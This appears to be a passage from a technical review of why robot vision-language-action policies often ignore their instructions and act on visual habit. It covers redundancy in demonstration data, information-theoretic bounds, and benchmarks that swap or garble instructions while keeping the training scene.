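Sometimes the false statement is part of the request. In *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Rudman, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2026) gave three models pictures of objects that the models had already counted correctly. The researchers then asked them to describe more objects than the picture showed, such as "Describe the four waterlilies" for a picture of three.

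With two to four objects in the picture, the models accepted the false number in the text in roughly 20% to 40% of cases, mostly when it was one too high. With more than four objects, the share approached 80% to 90%. Given a picture of nine cats, models would readily describe fifty-nine. They were also less confident about larger counts even when they counted correctly, which fits the idea that models rely more on text when the visual evidence is weak.

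The researchers found that between three and ten attention heads in each model were largely responsible for copying the false number from the prompt. They replaced the output of these heads with an average, which removes their information about the particular prompt. The share of responses with the false number fell from 43–64% to 1–10%, and the share with the true number rose from 31–46% to 71–78%. Accuracy on ordinary counting hardly fell. Two of the models are built on the same language model and have five of their ten most influential heads in common, so the copying probably comes from the language model.

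The models could still follow instructions without the heads that spread the false number. When the prompt told them to repeat a sentence if a certain object was in the picture, they did so correctly in 96% to 100% of cases.

### Text as evidence and text as an order

A passage that describes the sky as grey is evidence that can be wrong, so a model should rely on it less when the passage is doubtful and the picture is clear. An instruction such as "Put the ketchup in the basket" is neither true nor false, and a picture of ketchup and soup on a table doesn't contradict it. A better camera view is no reason for a robot to follow the instruction less closely.

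Some of the experiments put both a claim and an instruction in the same prompt. In tests by Deng and colleagues, a false description lowered Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy on photographs from 85.5% to 50.8%. Adding an instruction to focus on the image raised it only to 54.8%. A model can thus give much more weight to the claims in a prompt than to the instructions.

Dassen and colleagues ran a stricter test of whether models follow requests to rely on the image or the text. They asked a model to answer from one source, edited that source to support a new answer, and checked whether the model's answer changed to match. When asked to follow the image, models failed this check on at least a tenth of their initially correct answers in all 12 combinations of model and test. When asked to follow the text, they failed that often in only 5 of the 12. The models could do better, since adding one new word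 to the vocabulary and training only its numerical representation made them follow the image more reliably than requests in ordinary language did.

Still, an instruction about which source to trust is unusual. The question in each prompt is also a kind of instruction, and the models generally answer it. Their trouble with requests to "focus on the image" is weak evidence that they would ignore an ordinary request, such as one for ketchup.

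The rule for combining evidence applies only loosely to robots. It could describe a strong habit outweighing an order when the robot's usual task for a scene differs from the requested one, but it assumes that each source supports an answer on its own. "Pick up the left bowl" doesn't favour any particular movement until the camera shows where the bowls are. The words identify the object and the image gives its position, so their contributions to the movement can't simply be added. The interaction term that made almost no difference for Barua and colleagues should be essential here.

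Further training can easily change the balance between text and image, and this probably carries over to robots. Deng and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-NeXT-7B on just 1,000 examples, a fifth of them with misleading text. Its accuracy with false descriptions rose from 28.7% to 71.3%, while its accuracy on questions without a description fell by two points. Fine-tuning a robot can shift the balance towards the image just as quickly, as the 40 recordings of the two bags did.

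Some VLMs give text less weight than images and others give it more, so underweighting text is not a general trait of VLMs. Even a model that gives images more weight may follow the text when the text is clearer. When a robot ignores its instruction, the more likely cause is the training that turned the VLM into a robot policy.

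## Why robot demonstrations make the instruction redundant

To record demonstrations for a robot, an operator sets up a scene, steers the arm through a task, then puts the objects back and repeats the task, often dozens of times. *LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls this goal-driven collection and reports that, in the resulting data, a cabinet in the picture almost always goes with "open the cabinet" and a bottle with "pick up the bottle". Anyone who knows the dataset can therefore guess the instruction from the image.

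An instruction is redundant when its scene never appears with a different instruction. Some researchers also blame the small number of instructions. *LA4VLA* (2026) notes that one recording can contain hundreds or thousands of pairs of image and movement but usually has only one instruction. This imbalance alone doesn't make the instruction redundant. The recordings in LIBERO's Goal suite also have one instruction for many images, but policies trained on them need the instruction to choose the task because the same scene appears with other instructions.

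### How much the instruction can add

Let v be the camera images, ℓ the instruction and a the movement. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a movement given both inputs is

π(a | v, ℓ) = p(ℓ | a, v) · p(a | v) / p(ℓ | v)

All these probabilities describe the recordings. The visual prior p(a | v) is how often movement a occurs in scene v. The term p(ℓ | v) is how often instruction ℓ accompanies that scene, and p(ℓ | a, v) is how often it does when the robot also makes movement a. The result, π(a | v, ℓ), is called the posterior.

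Suppose half the recordings in a kitchen show the robot turning on the stove and half show it putting a bowl on a plate. Given the scene alone, the prior probability that the robot reaches for the stove's knob is 0.5, and so is the probability that the instruction is "turn on the stove". If the robot reaches for the knob, the probability of that instruction is 1. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of the reach given the instruction is 1 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 1, so the instruction doubles the probability of the right movement.

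If every recording in the kitchen shows the robot turning on the stove, then p(ℓ | a, v) and p(ℓ | v) are both 1, they cancel, and only the prior is left:

π(a | v, ℓ) = p(a | v)

Lian and colleagues describe this as the posterior collapsing into the prior. A network can now imitate the recordings perfectly without using the instruction.

Most datasets fall somewhere between these two cases, and information theory gives a way to measure where. The entropy H(ℓ | v) is the average uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the scene. For a single scene it is the sum of −p(ℓ | v) · log₂ p(ℓ | v) over the possible instructions, in bits. The conditional mutual information I(ℓ; a | v) is how much the instruction tells you about the right movement once you have seen the scene. The two are related by

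I(ℓ; a | v) = H(ℓ | v) − H(ℓ | a, v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

The inequality holds because H(ℓ | a, v), the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing both the scene and the movement, cannot be negative. So the less uncertainty there is about the instruction after seeing the scene, the less information the instruction can add about the movement.

| Tasks recorded in the scene | Uncertainty about the instruction | Best possible score without the instruction |
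|---|---|---|
| One | 0 bits | 100% |
| Two, split 95% to 5% | 0.29 bits | 95% |
| Two, equally common | 1 bit | 50% |
| Ten, equally common | 3.3 bits | 10% |

The figure in the second row is 0.95 × 0.074 + 0.05 × 4.32 = 0.29. This dataset contains a second task, but a policy that always does the first one is still right 95% of the time.

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, translate the bound into training loss. Let L_VLA be the lowest average loss that a policy can reach with images and instructions, L_VA the lowest it can reach with images alone, and ε an upper limit on H(ℓ | v). Then

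L_VLA ≤ L_VA ≤ L_VLA + ε

With the 95/5 split, ignoring the instruction raises the average loss by at most 0.29 bits per example. When each scene has only one task, ignoring it doesn't raise the loss at all, so training cannot reward the network for using the instruction.

The images also reveal more about the task as the robot moves. In the Goal suite, the first image is consistent with all ten tasks, but once the hand is close to the stove, there is little doubt about which one the robot is doing. So even in this suite, many training images largely determine the next action.

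### Policies trained without instructions

Lian and colleagues tested how well a policy can learn from its training data when it sees only images. They trained a policy built on the four-billion-parameter VLM Qwen3-VL with the instruction hidden throughout. Removing the instruction only after training would instead have measured how much the policy had come to rely on it.

The first experiment used RoboCasa, a simulated benchmark in which a humanoid robot does 24 tabletop tasks, such as putting a can in a drawer and closing it. The policy without instructions succeeded in 44.6% of trials, and the ordinary policy with instructions succeeded in 47.8%. Each policy had 1,200 trials, 50 per task, so a gap of this size could be due to chance.

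The two policies differed much more on individual tasks than on average, however. The policy without instructions did better at putting a bottle in a cabinet (70% against 46%) and much worse at moving an object from a plate to a bowl (26% against 60%). Any two separately trained networks will differ somewhat, but the instruction probably mattered for some tasks.

The second experiment used LIBERO, with one policy trained on all four suites:

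| Suite | Trained with instructions | Trained without instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

The Goal result is almost exactly the 10% expected from the information argument for ten equally common tasks. In Object, the instruction made no useful difference.

*Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in a policy with 48.9 million parameters and no VLM. Training it without instructions lowered success in the Goal suite from 95.8% to 9.2%, while success in the other suites fell by at most 11.2 points. The pattern therefore doesn't depend on how a VLM weighs text against images.

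Chen and colleagues also trained a small classifier to identify the task from the policy's internal representation of the images. Without instructions, it identified 8.6% of the Goal tasks from the first image, about the same as guessing. This is a useful check on how much a scene reveals about the task. Lian and colleagues estimated H(ℓ | v) for Goal by measuring how well their models predicted the instruction's text from the images, and got about 12 bits per token for the ordinary policy. Ten equally common instructions have only 3.3 bits of entropy in total, so the estimate must mostly reflect how badly the model predicted the text and is little guide to the data.

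In their third experiment, Lian and colleagues trained policies on BridgeData V2 and Fractal, two large collections of real robot recordings with more varied scenes. The training loss was 0.13 without instructions and 0.08 with them. They then tested the policies in SimplerEnv, a simulation that looks different from the recordings. The policy without instructions almost never succeeded, while the one with instructions succeeded in 55.2% of trials.

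The researchers consider the two losses comparable and suspect that the network inferred the task from cues such as lighting or background. That is plausible, but they did not identify the cues, and 0.13 is over 60% higher than 0.08. The loss is also averaged over all images, including those that show a movement already under way, so a small difference in the average could hide a large one at the start, when the robot has to choose an object. The experiment does show that a fairly low training loss is poor evidence that a policy will perform the right task in an unfamiliar scene.

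### When the scene is enough

One could object that it is sensible for these policies to infer the task from the scene when the scene alone determines it. Doing so is efficient, and the instruction is one more input that can cause errors.

Chen and colleagues tested their small policy on RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark with 50 tasks for a two-armed robot. The classifier identified the task from the first image alone more than 99.9% of the time. When the policy was trained without instructions, its success rate was higher, at 78.5% compared with 75.8% in the standard scenes and 76.1% compared with 73.4% in randomised ones. They trained each version only once, so the gain may be due to chance, but the policy didn't need the instruction for these tasks.

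This defence works as long as people's requests follow the pattern of the recordings. The operators' schedule determines that pattern, so it is a poor guide to what people want. If all fifty recordings of a cabinet show it being opened, the cabinet alone is enough to predict the task in the dataset, but the owner of a real cabinet will sometimes want it closed or left alone. If 30% of requests in a scene differ from the usual task, a policy that infers the task from the scene can satisfy at most 70% of requests, and it fails on the ones where the owner's instruction was needed.

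### Pooled datasets that barely overlap

Pooling recordings from many laboratories adds tasks but can still leave the instruction redundant. Xing and colleagues examined 27 of the datasets in Open X-Embodiment and found that each has far less visual variety than ordinary image collections and that their images hardly overlap. A policy can therefore recognize the dataset from a familiar background, which narrows the likely tasks to a short list. Three policies trained on the pool showed this effect in simulation. When asked to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one dataset, they consistently tried to pick up a Coke can, a task found only in another.

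The researchers derived a formula for the simplest case, two equally large datasets that have no instructions or camera views in common. Within each dataset, views and instructions are independent. On a scale from 0 to 1, the link between view and instruction in the pool is

4 / (C + 4)

where C is the sum of four entropies, one for the instructions and one for the views in each dataset. In the experiment with the two bags, each camera view went with one instruction, so C is 0 and the link has its maximum strength of 1. If each dataset instead had four equally common instructions and four equally common views, each entropy would be 2 bits, C would be 8, and the strength would fall to a third.

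Part of that fall comes from the way the scale is defined. The view still gives one bit of information in both cases, because the background shows which dataset a recording comes from and so rules out every instruction from the other dataset. The real improvement is that each view now fits four instructions, so H(ℓ | v) rises from 0 to 2 bits and the policy has to use the instruction it is given to choose among them.

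Overlap between the datasets weakens the link. Xing and colleagues added recordings of a third object, filmed from both sides, to the data for the two bags. The shortcut score fell from 0.6 to 0, and success with the swapped views rose from 20% to 75%. The new recordings didn't show either bag from the other bag's side, so the policy had learned something more general than the extra task. The result is strong evidence that the data caused the original failure, since the researchers changed the data and kept the model.

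More variety can also hurt performance. In simulation, the researchers increased the number of camera views from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own view. Success on new combinations of view and task fell to zero because every view again identified one task.

### Too many image tokens, or a damaged VLM

Two other explanations concern the model. One is the imbalance between image tokens and language tokens that worried Fang and colleagues. The contrast between Goal and Object showed that this imbalance cannot be the whole explanation.

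Low attention to the words doesn't seem to be a sufficient explanation either. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) examined failed episodes in which the researchers had added a correction to the original instruction. Depending on the model, the correction received between 0.41 and 1.03 times as much attention as the original instruction. But no model clearly did better with the right correction than with its opposite, even among those that gave the correction and the original instruction comparable attention. These ratios compare attention to different words, so they are only indirect evidence about attention to words versus images.

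Chen and colleagues' results suggest that how image tokens are selected matters more than how many there are, so they support the token explanation less than they first seem to. Their policy succeeded in 55.8% of Goal trials when it passed on all 256 image tokens from each camera, and in 95.8% when it compressed them to 48, using the instruction to select what to keep from the image. When the researchers added a penalty that squeezed all the tokens regardless of the instruction, success fell to 33.0%, still with 48 tokens.

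The other explanation is that fine-tuning damages the VLM's grasp of language, and such damage does occur. After robot training, Lian and colleagues' ordinary policy answered a written mathematics problem with repetitive gibberish. In *APT*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attribute the damage to the action expert, which starts with random weights. They argue that it quickly learns to rely on the images and sends harmful training signals back into the VLM.

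If this damage were the main cause, blocking the signals should help a great deal. The researchers tried this on a simulated pick-and-place benchmark with random layouts, where a policy needs the instruction to know which object to pick up. These are the success rates for different ways of training their own design:

| Training | Unseen objects | Unseen containers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary joint training | 56% | 66% |
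| Signals to the VLM blocked | 58% | 40% |
| Action expert trained first without language, signals blocked | 74% | 90% |
| Action expert trained first without language, signals not blocked | 84% | 92% |

Blocking the signals achieved little by itself. First training the action expert on images and movements helped more, and made it unnecessary to protect the VLM. So the action expert's state at the start of joint training seems to matter more than keeping the VLM unchanged.

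Lian and colleagues tried another way to preserve the VLM's language ability, by also training it to predict the instruction from the image. The model stayed fluent, but its success rate in SimplerEnv rose only from 55.2% to 56.9%. When asked about large language models, it responded with an instruction to pick up broccoli. This training strengthens the link from scene to instruction that causes the problem, so it is a poor test of whether preserving language better would help. Damage to the VLM probably makes unfamiliar wording and objects harder for a policy to handle, but it doesn't explain why the same network can use instructions in one suite and ignore them in another.

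### What the bound leaves open

The information argument covers only the recordings, but a policy also contains what its network learned in pretraining. If a request never occurs in a given scene, p(ℓ | v) and p(ℓ | a, v) are both zero, so the formula for the posterior divides zero by zero and the recordings don't determine what the policy should do. Training on them neither rewards nor penalizes following such a request, so what the network learned in pretraining can determine whether the policy follows it.

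In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) demonstrated this by deliberately making the instruction redundant. They fine-tuned OpenVLA on the Goal recordings after painting a small coloured square in the corner of the outside camera's images, with a different colour for each of the ten tasks. The colour identified the task in every image, so H(ℓ | v) was 0. They fine-tuned a second copy of the model on the same recordings without the squares.

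The researchers then told each policy to do a different task from the one indicated by the scene and any coloured square. The policy trained with squares completed the requested task in 92% of trials, and the other policy in 93%. When the instruction was unreadable, the policy trained with squares did the task that matched the square in only 7% to 8% of trials, so it had not learned what the colours meant.

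Xie and Alanwar argue that the pretrained network could already use the instruction to fit the recordings, so the square added little. In Object, by contrast, the network's image encoder already represents the layout well, so the layout has an advantage from the start of fine-tuning. This explanation fits the results, but a small square in a corner may also be hard to learn from in a short round of fine-tuning. A change of camera affects the whole image, which may be why π0 took that shortcut so readily with the two bags.

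Redundant instructions make a scene shortcut possible, but the model and its training affect how much the policy relies on it. When Xie and Alanwar changed the instruction in an Object scene to name another task's object, OpenVLA-OFT did the requested task in at most 1% of trials and the scene's usual task in nearly all the rest. π0.5 did the requested task in 28%, the usual one in 30% and neither in 42%. Both models had trained on LIBERO recordings, and both followed 97% of swapped instructions in Goal. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, also found that models differ in how much they need the redundant instruction. When it was left empty in Object, OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded in 96% of trials and X-VLA in 60%.

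Even data that require the instruction may not teach a policy what the words refer to. To do well in Goal, a policy only needs to pick one of ten recorded tasks, which takes 3.3 bits of information. It can do this by treating the sentences as ten labels, without connecting the word "bowl" with the bowl in front of it. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) reports that altered instructions in Goal made a policy carry out other tasks from its training instead of the one requested.

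## Tests that keep the scene and change the instruction

If a robot was trained on only one task in a scene, its success rate there is the same whether it follows the instruction or just recognises the scene. To tell the two apart, researchers keep the training scene and change the instruction. When Jiang and colleagues asked four policies for a different object on a simulated table, the policies went for the usual one in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials. When Xie and Alanwar asked a policy for a different task in a simulated kitchen, it did the requested task in 97% of trials. The results differ mainly because the policies were trained on one task at each table and ten in the kitchen.

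### Five ways to change an instruction

Suppose the usual instruction is "put the bowl on the plate" and the bowl is black. Researchers have changed such instructions in five ways, and each supports a different conclusion.

| Change | Example | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the instruction | (nothing) | If the robot still succeeds, the scene alone is enough for it to do the task |
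| Paraphrase it | "Set the bowl down on the plate" | If the robot fails, it depends on the exact wording |
| Garble it | "Put the volcano on the sock" | If the behaviour changes, the words have some influence |
| Contradict the scene | "Put the white bowl on the plate" | If the robot still succeeds, the false detail did not stop it |
| Request another feasible task | "Turn on the stove" | The task that the robot does shows whether the words select it |

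A policy that succeeds without an instruction must have inferred the task from the scene, so its success is direct evidence of a visual prior. It doesn't show that the policy would ignore an instruction if given one. Researchers also need to check that the instruction is gone. Jang and colleagues warn that programs for running these policies differ in how they handle an empty instruction, and one replaces it with "Perform the task."

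Garbling the instruction can also make a policy seem to follow language more closely than it does. A policy might put the ketchup in the basket whenever the sentence resembles one from training, and move erratically otherwise. A random sentence would cut its success from nearly 100% to nearly 0%, but if someone asked for the milk in a familiar kind of sentence, it would still fetch the ketchup. The drop in success shows that the words affect the policy's behavior, but not whether they determine which object it picks.

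If a policy also succeeds with a nonsense instruction, its success with a paraphrase is no evidence that it understands the sentence. In LIBERO's Object suite, for example, OpenVLA-OFT does as well with gibberish as with the real instruction.

A request for another feasible task, or *counterfactual instruction*, is the most informative of the five. The robot can do the requested task, the usual one, or neither, and a good test reports all three outcomes. It also measures how often the robot does the requested task without being asked, because the request will sometimes match the robot's habit.

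### Deleted and garbled instructions

Fang and colleagues deleted the instruction for three policies. These are their success rates:

| Policy | Spatial | Object | Long | Goal | Average | Average with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 83.2% | 98.2% | 85.0% | 10.0% | 69.1% | 97.1% |
| π0.5 | 68.2% | 56.6% | 71.6% | 10.2% | 51.7% | 96.9% |
| π0 | 28.0% | 26.8% | 15.6% | 3.4% | 18.5% | 94.2% |

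All three do badly in Goal, where the scene doesn't identify the task. In the other suites they differ a lot, even though they were trained on the same LIBERO recordings. OpenVLA-OFT succeeds almost as often without the instruction, while π0's success rate falls by more than half.

The researchers also tried the reverse, giving the policies an instruction and no images. Scores fell to nearly zero, which Fang and colleagues take as a sign of strong reliance on vision. Those scores are weak evidence about how a policy chooses its task, because a robot that can't see the bowl can't pick it up, even if it follows the instruction. When Xie and Alanwar degraded the camera images in Goal, the share of requested tasks that OpenVLA-OFT completed fell from 97% to 11%, even though the policy was clearly using the instruction to choose its task.

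Two robustness benchmarks built on LIBERO in 2025 also changed the instructions. According to Jang and colleagues' summary, *LIBERO-PRO*, by Zhou, Xu and colleagues, found that policies' outputs stayed nearly the same when the instructions were corrupted. *LIBERO-Plus*, by Fei, Wang and colleagues, compared seven kinds of disturbance and found that changing the instructions caused the second-smallest average drop in success.

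A small drop in performance is a good result if the new instruction means the same as the old one, but if the new instruction is meaningless, it suggests that the robot ignores instructions. How to interpret the drop also depends on the scene. Xie and Alanwar point out that LIBERO-PRO's examples of ignored instructions come from the Object suite, where the layout already predicts the task. Jang and colleagues add that in a scene with several possible tasks, a robot that fails the original task may have completed another one, which neither benchmark's result rules out.

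Jiang and colleagues tested mildly and heavily garbled instructions. In the mild version, they replaced object names with random nouns, such as "volcano" or "trophy". In the heavy version, they discarded the instruction and filled a template with random words, producing sentences like "Please inspect the purple volcano carefully." They counted a trial as a success if the robot still did the original task.

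| Policy | Object: original | Object: random nouns | Object: random sentence | Goal: original | Goal: random nouns | Goal: random sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 98.2% | 96.6% | 64.9% | 98.0% | 81.5% | 11.7% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 98.5% | 94.4% | 52.8% | 97.5% | 75.2% | 4.0% |
| Fast-WAM | 100.0% | 92.6% | 87.0% | 97.0% | 49.0% | 4.8% |
| LingBot-VA | 99.6% | 83.4% | 49.2% | 97.2% | 61.4% | 12.0% |

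The scores with random nouns in Goal are surprisingly high, and one likely reason is that many instructions still identified the task even after the replacement. The list of nouns to replace includes "bowl", "plate" and "basket" but leaves out "stove", "ketchup" and "milk", so "turn on the stove" contains nothing to replace. In other instructions, the verb or a remaining noun could be enough to identify the task.

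Even in Object, where the scene identifies the task, the random sentences cut GR00T N1.7's success almost in half. Yet when asked for a different object in these scenes, in a sentence of the usual form, it completed the usual task in 90.9% of trials and the requested one in 0.5%. This is close to the imaginary ketchup policy, because strange language strongly affects what the network does, but familiar language almost never determines which object it picks.

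### Instructions that contradict the scene

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring Linguistic Grounding in VLA Models via Train-Free Attention Recalibration*, introduced a test called ICBench, which makes small changes to 30 LIBERO instructions so that they no longer fit the scene. There are four kinds of change:

- a false description of the object to be moved ("the white bowl" when the bowl is black)
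- a false description of the destination ("the black plate")
- both at once
- a false spatial relation ("under the cabinet" for "on the cabinet").

The researchers reason that a policy that understands the changed instruction should fail or hold back, so a high success rate at the original task is a bad sign. Before they tried a remedy of their own, success ranged from 76.4% to 99.8% across the three policies, three suites and four kinds of change. They subtract the success rate with the changed instruction from the rate with the normal one to get a *linguistic grounding score*. For π0 in Goal with a false spatial relation, the score is 95.8 − 76.4 = 19.4 points, the highest for any policy without the remedy. For OpenVLA-OFT in Goal with a false destination, it is 98.0 − 98.2 = −0.2 points.

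OpenVLA-OFT completes about 10% of Goal tasks without an instruction and between 90.2% and 98.4% with a contradictory one, so it must be getting the task from the sentence. Zhang and colleagues' term for this result, "linguistic blindness", therefore can't be right for Goal. The altered sentences keep nearly all the words that distinguish one task from another, so a policy that picks out "bowl" and "plate" and skips "white" would get similar scores. On Object tasks, OpenVLA-OFT does as well with no sentence at all, and its high scores there are what one would expect if it ignored the words.

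The score also wrongly counts any fall in success as better grounding. A policy that drops the bowl because an unusual phrase confused it gains as many points as one that notices the contradiction. It also isn't obvious that a robot should do nothing when someone asks for the white bowl and only black ones are present. A helpful person might ask which bowl was meant, or bring a black one. "Put the bottle under the cabinet" is a clearer case, because a robot that puts the bottle on top of the cabinet has done something the user didn't ask for.

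### Asking for something else

In LIBERO-CF, Fang and colleagues wrote new, feasible instructions for existing LIBERO scenes. The test has four suites. In CF-Spatial (15 tasks), the targets are objects that were only in the background during training. CF-Object (10) uses a different target object from the usual one, and CF-Long (10) uses longer tasks with new targets. In CF-OOD (15), the targets are objects that weren't in the fine-tuning data. Each policy attempted every task 50 times.

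The researchers measured two things. The *grounding rate* is the share of trials in which the gripper touches the object named in the instruction, whether or not the robot finishes the task. The *success rate* is the share in which it completes the task. They computed both for the requested task, which they call the "faithful" result, and for the task that the robot had learned for the scene, the "biased" result. These are the averages over the four suites:

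| Policy | Touched the requested object | Touched the trained object | Completed the requested task | Completed the trained task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 83.6% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 63.0% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 65.6% | 13.2% | 60.9% |
| X-VLA | 37.3% | 56.1% | 13.8% | 39.3% |

A robot can touch both objects in the same trial, so the first two columns can add up to more than 100% in a single suite.

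All four policies did the old task far more often than the new one. Lack of skill doesn't explain this, because they completed the old task in the same trials. The results also show that deleting the instruction is a poor test of whether a policy follows it. Without an instruction, π0 succeeded in only 18.5% of trials and π0.5 in 51.7%, so π0 seemed to depend much more on language. But when given a new instruction, the two touched the right object about equally often, and π0 still mostly did the wrong task.

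The averages hide large differences between suites. π0 touched the requested object in 70.9% of CF-Spatial trials but only 6.0% of CF-Object trials. X-VLA completed 47.6% of the new tasks in CF-Long and fell back on the old task in only 9.1% of trials there, but it completed none of the new tasks in CF-Object. How well a policy follows instructions can depend heavily on the scene, so a single score doesn't mean much.

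Fang and colleagues then removed the trained object from the CF-Spatial scenes and kept the same new instructions:

| Policy | Touched the requested object: before → after removal | Completed the requested task: before → after removal |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 6.8% → 31.9% | 1.1% → 14.4% |
| π0 | 70.9% → 92.7% | 34.4% → 51.1% |
| π0.5 | 39.3% → 68.5% | 24.4% → 54.4% |

The policies could evidently do many of the tasks they had failed before, and the trained object had been drawing them away. Some of the gain in touches may be due to chance, because a robot that ignores the instruction is more likely to touch the right object when there is one fewer on the table. Chance does not as easily explain the rise in completed tasks, which doubled from 20.0% to 40.0% on average.

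The positions of π0.5's grasps suggest a conflict between habit and instruction. Its grasps clustered tightly around the trained object when it was given the usual instruction, and still centred on that object when it was given none. With a new instruction, they spread over both the requested object and the trained one, so the instruction had some influence even in trials where π0.5 didn't follow it.

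LIBERO-CF is a demanding test because it includes requests for objects that the robot never handled in training. Jiang and colleagues used an easier test, in which all the requested objects appear in LIBERO's training recordings and the destination and kind of movement stay the same. Each Object scene has six objects, and they asked in turn for each of the five that are not usually requested there, always with the sentence "pick up the … and place it in the basket". They recorded which object the robot clearly headed for and which task it completed. They also tested two of the policies on a real robot in six scenes.

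| Setting | Policy | Headed for the requested object | Headed for the usual object | Completed the requested task | Completed the usual task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | π0.5 | 13.0% | 86.5% | 11.5% | 69.5% |
| Simulation | GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% | 96.5% | 0.5% | 90.9% |
| Simulation | Fast-WAM | 0.5% | 98.3% | 0.0% | 95.0% |
| Simulation | LingBot-VA | 1.8% | 96.3% | 1.3% | 84.4% |
| Real robot | π0.5 | 10.8% | 80.8% | 5.8% | 74.2% |
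| Real robot | GR00T N1.7 | 4.2% | 94.2% | 3.3% | 90.8% |

The two world-action models, Fast-WAM and LingBot-VA, did no better than the VLAs, so learning to predict video had not made them better at following instructions. On the real robot, all six scenes contained the same six objects in different arrangements. The policies therefore couldn't identify the usual target from the set of objects present, and must have learned it from the objects' positions or some other detail of the view.

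π0.5 usually failed to complete the requested task in three studies that changed the requested object in LIBERO's Object scenes, but the exact failure rate is uncertain. Fang and colleagues found that it completed the requested task in 5.8% of trials and the usual task in 66.8%. The figures were 11.5% and 69.5% for Jiang and colleagues, and 28% and 30% for Xie and Alanwar. The three teams chose their requests differently and ran the policy with their own test programs, and either difference could explain the gap.

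### Ten tasks in one kitchen

The same kind of test gives the opposite result in LIBERO's Goal suite. Xie and Alanwar set up the kitchen as it is at the start of one task and gave the instruction for another. They then checked which of the ten tasks the robot had completed. They also degraded the new instruction step by step:

| Form of the new instruction | OpenVLA-OFT did the requested task | π0.5 did the requested task |
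|---|---|---|
| Original sentence | 97% | 97% |
| Paraphrase | 97% | 96% |
| Content words only | 74% | 82% |
| Some words missing | 67% | 77% |
| Gibberish or nothing | 10–13% | 7–12% |

This is good evidence that the instruction determines which task the policies perform. They still follow paraphrased instructions, but they comply less often as the wording loses information. With the least informative instructions, both policies fall back on one default task, such as turning on the stove, and are scored as successful only when that is the task requested.

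Jang and colleagues found the same with two versions of GR00T N1.7, each tested from 200 starting positions in the kitchen. The versions completed the requested task in 92.0% and 96.0% of trials. From the same starting positions without an instruction, they completed that task in 3.0% and 5.0%, so the instruction raised the completion rate by about 90 percentage points. One version did the task that the starting position came from in 0.5% of trials, and the other never did.

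GR00T N1.7 thus follows instructions almost perfectly in Goal and almost never in Object. The two studies used different versions of the model, which might explain the gap, but Xie and Alanwar ruled this out for OpenVLA-OFT by testing a single policy trained on all four suites. It did the requested task in 98% of Goal trials and 0% of Object trials, so the policy's general ability to use language can't explain the difference.

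*Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) reports the number of tasks per scene from LIBERO's specification files. Goal has ten tasks in a single scene, Object has one task in each of its ten scenes, and eight of Long's nine scenes have one task each.

The two suites test different abilities, however, which complicates comparing them. In Goal, the robot has practised every requested task in the kitchen where it is tested, so the test measures whether a policy can choose among known tasks in a known scene. In Object, it has practised fetching the milk, but at a different table with other objects around it, so the test measures whether it can carry a known task over to a scene where it has always done something else. A policy that treats the ten sentences as labels could pass the Goal test but not the Object test.

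*InstructMove* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether policies can follow instructions in arrangements they have never seen. Each simulated scene contains several objects the robot could pick up, and only the instruction specifies which one to take. In the category task, the target stands among five objects of other kinds. In the attribute task, the scene includes two other objects of the same kind as the target that differ in colour, size, shape or material. In the spatial task, there is one other object of the same kind, and the robot has to resolve a phrase such as "left of" or "behind". The researchers fine-tuned four policies on 100 demonstrations per task, spread about evenly over the objects so that none was the usual target.

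They then took 100 new scenes with objects that weren't in the training data and gave π0.5 two instructions for each scene. With the original instruction, it reached the named object in 74% of trials and lifted it in 48%. When they named another object in the same scene, the figures were 72% and 53%. So changing the target made little difference. With six objects to choose from, a robot that picked at random would be right about 17% of the time.

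This result shows that a policy can follow a new request in a new scene, and that the failures in LIBERO's Object suite aren't inevitable for this kind of model. π0.5 is the same model that kept going for the usual object when Jiang and colleagues asked for another. Fine-tuning had tied each arrangement to one object in their test, but gave the model no reason to make that link in InstructMove. Even in InstructMove, though, the instruction determined only which object the robot took, since the robot also reached for something without an instruction.

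The number of tasks per scene probably doesn't fully explain the pattern in LIBERO. Xie and Alanwar describe it as a correlation over three suites, and their policy kept following the instruction in the Goal suite even after coloured squares had made it redundant. The training method matters too, since π0.5 was easier to redirect than OpenVLA-OFT in the same Object scenes.

### Choosing the object and handling it

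A robot can understand a request and still fail to carry it out. InstructMove scores the two separately. *Reach* means the gripper came close to the right object, and *lift* means the robot picked it up.

| Policy | Category: reach / lift | Attribute: reach / lift | Spatial: reach / lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 82% / 57% | 81% / 62% | 46% / 15% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 76% / 17% | 76% / 7% | 50% / 1% |
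| Motus | 41% / 10% | 69% / 17% | 51% / 2% |
| π0 | 34% / 4% | 44% / 5% | 36% / 2% |

GR00T N1.7 reaches for the right object about three times in four, nearly as often as π0.5, but then usually fails to pick it up. If only successful lifts were counted, the model would seem hardly to follow instructions at all, even though much of the problem is poor grasping.

The spatial results are weak even by the more generous measure. Each scene has two candidates, so a policy choosing at random would be right half the time, and none of the four policies did clearly better than that. The category task has more candidates, so a reach score of 50% is good there but no better than chance in the spatial task.

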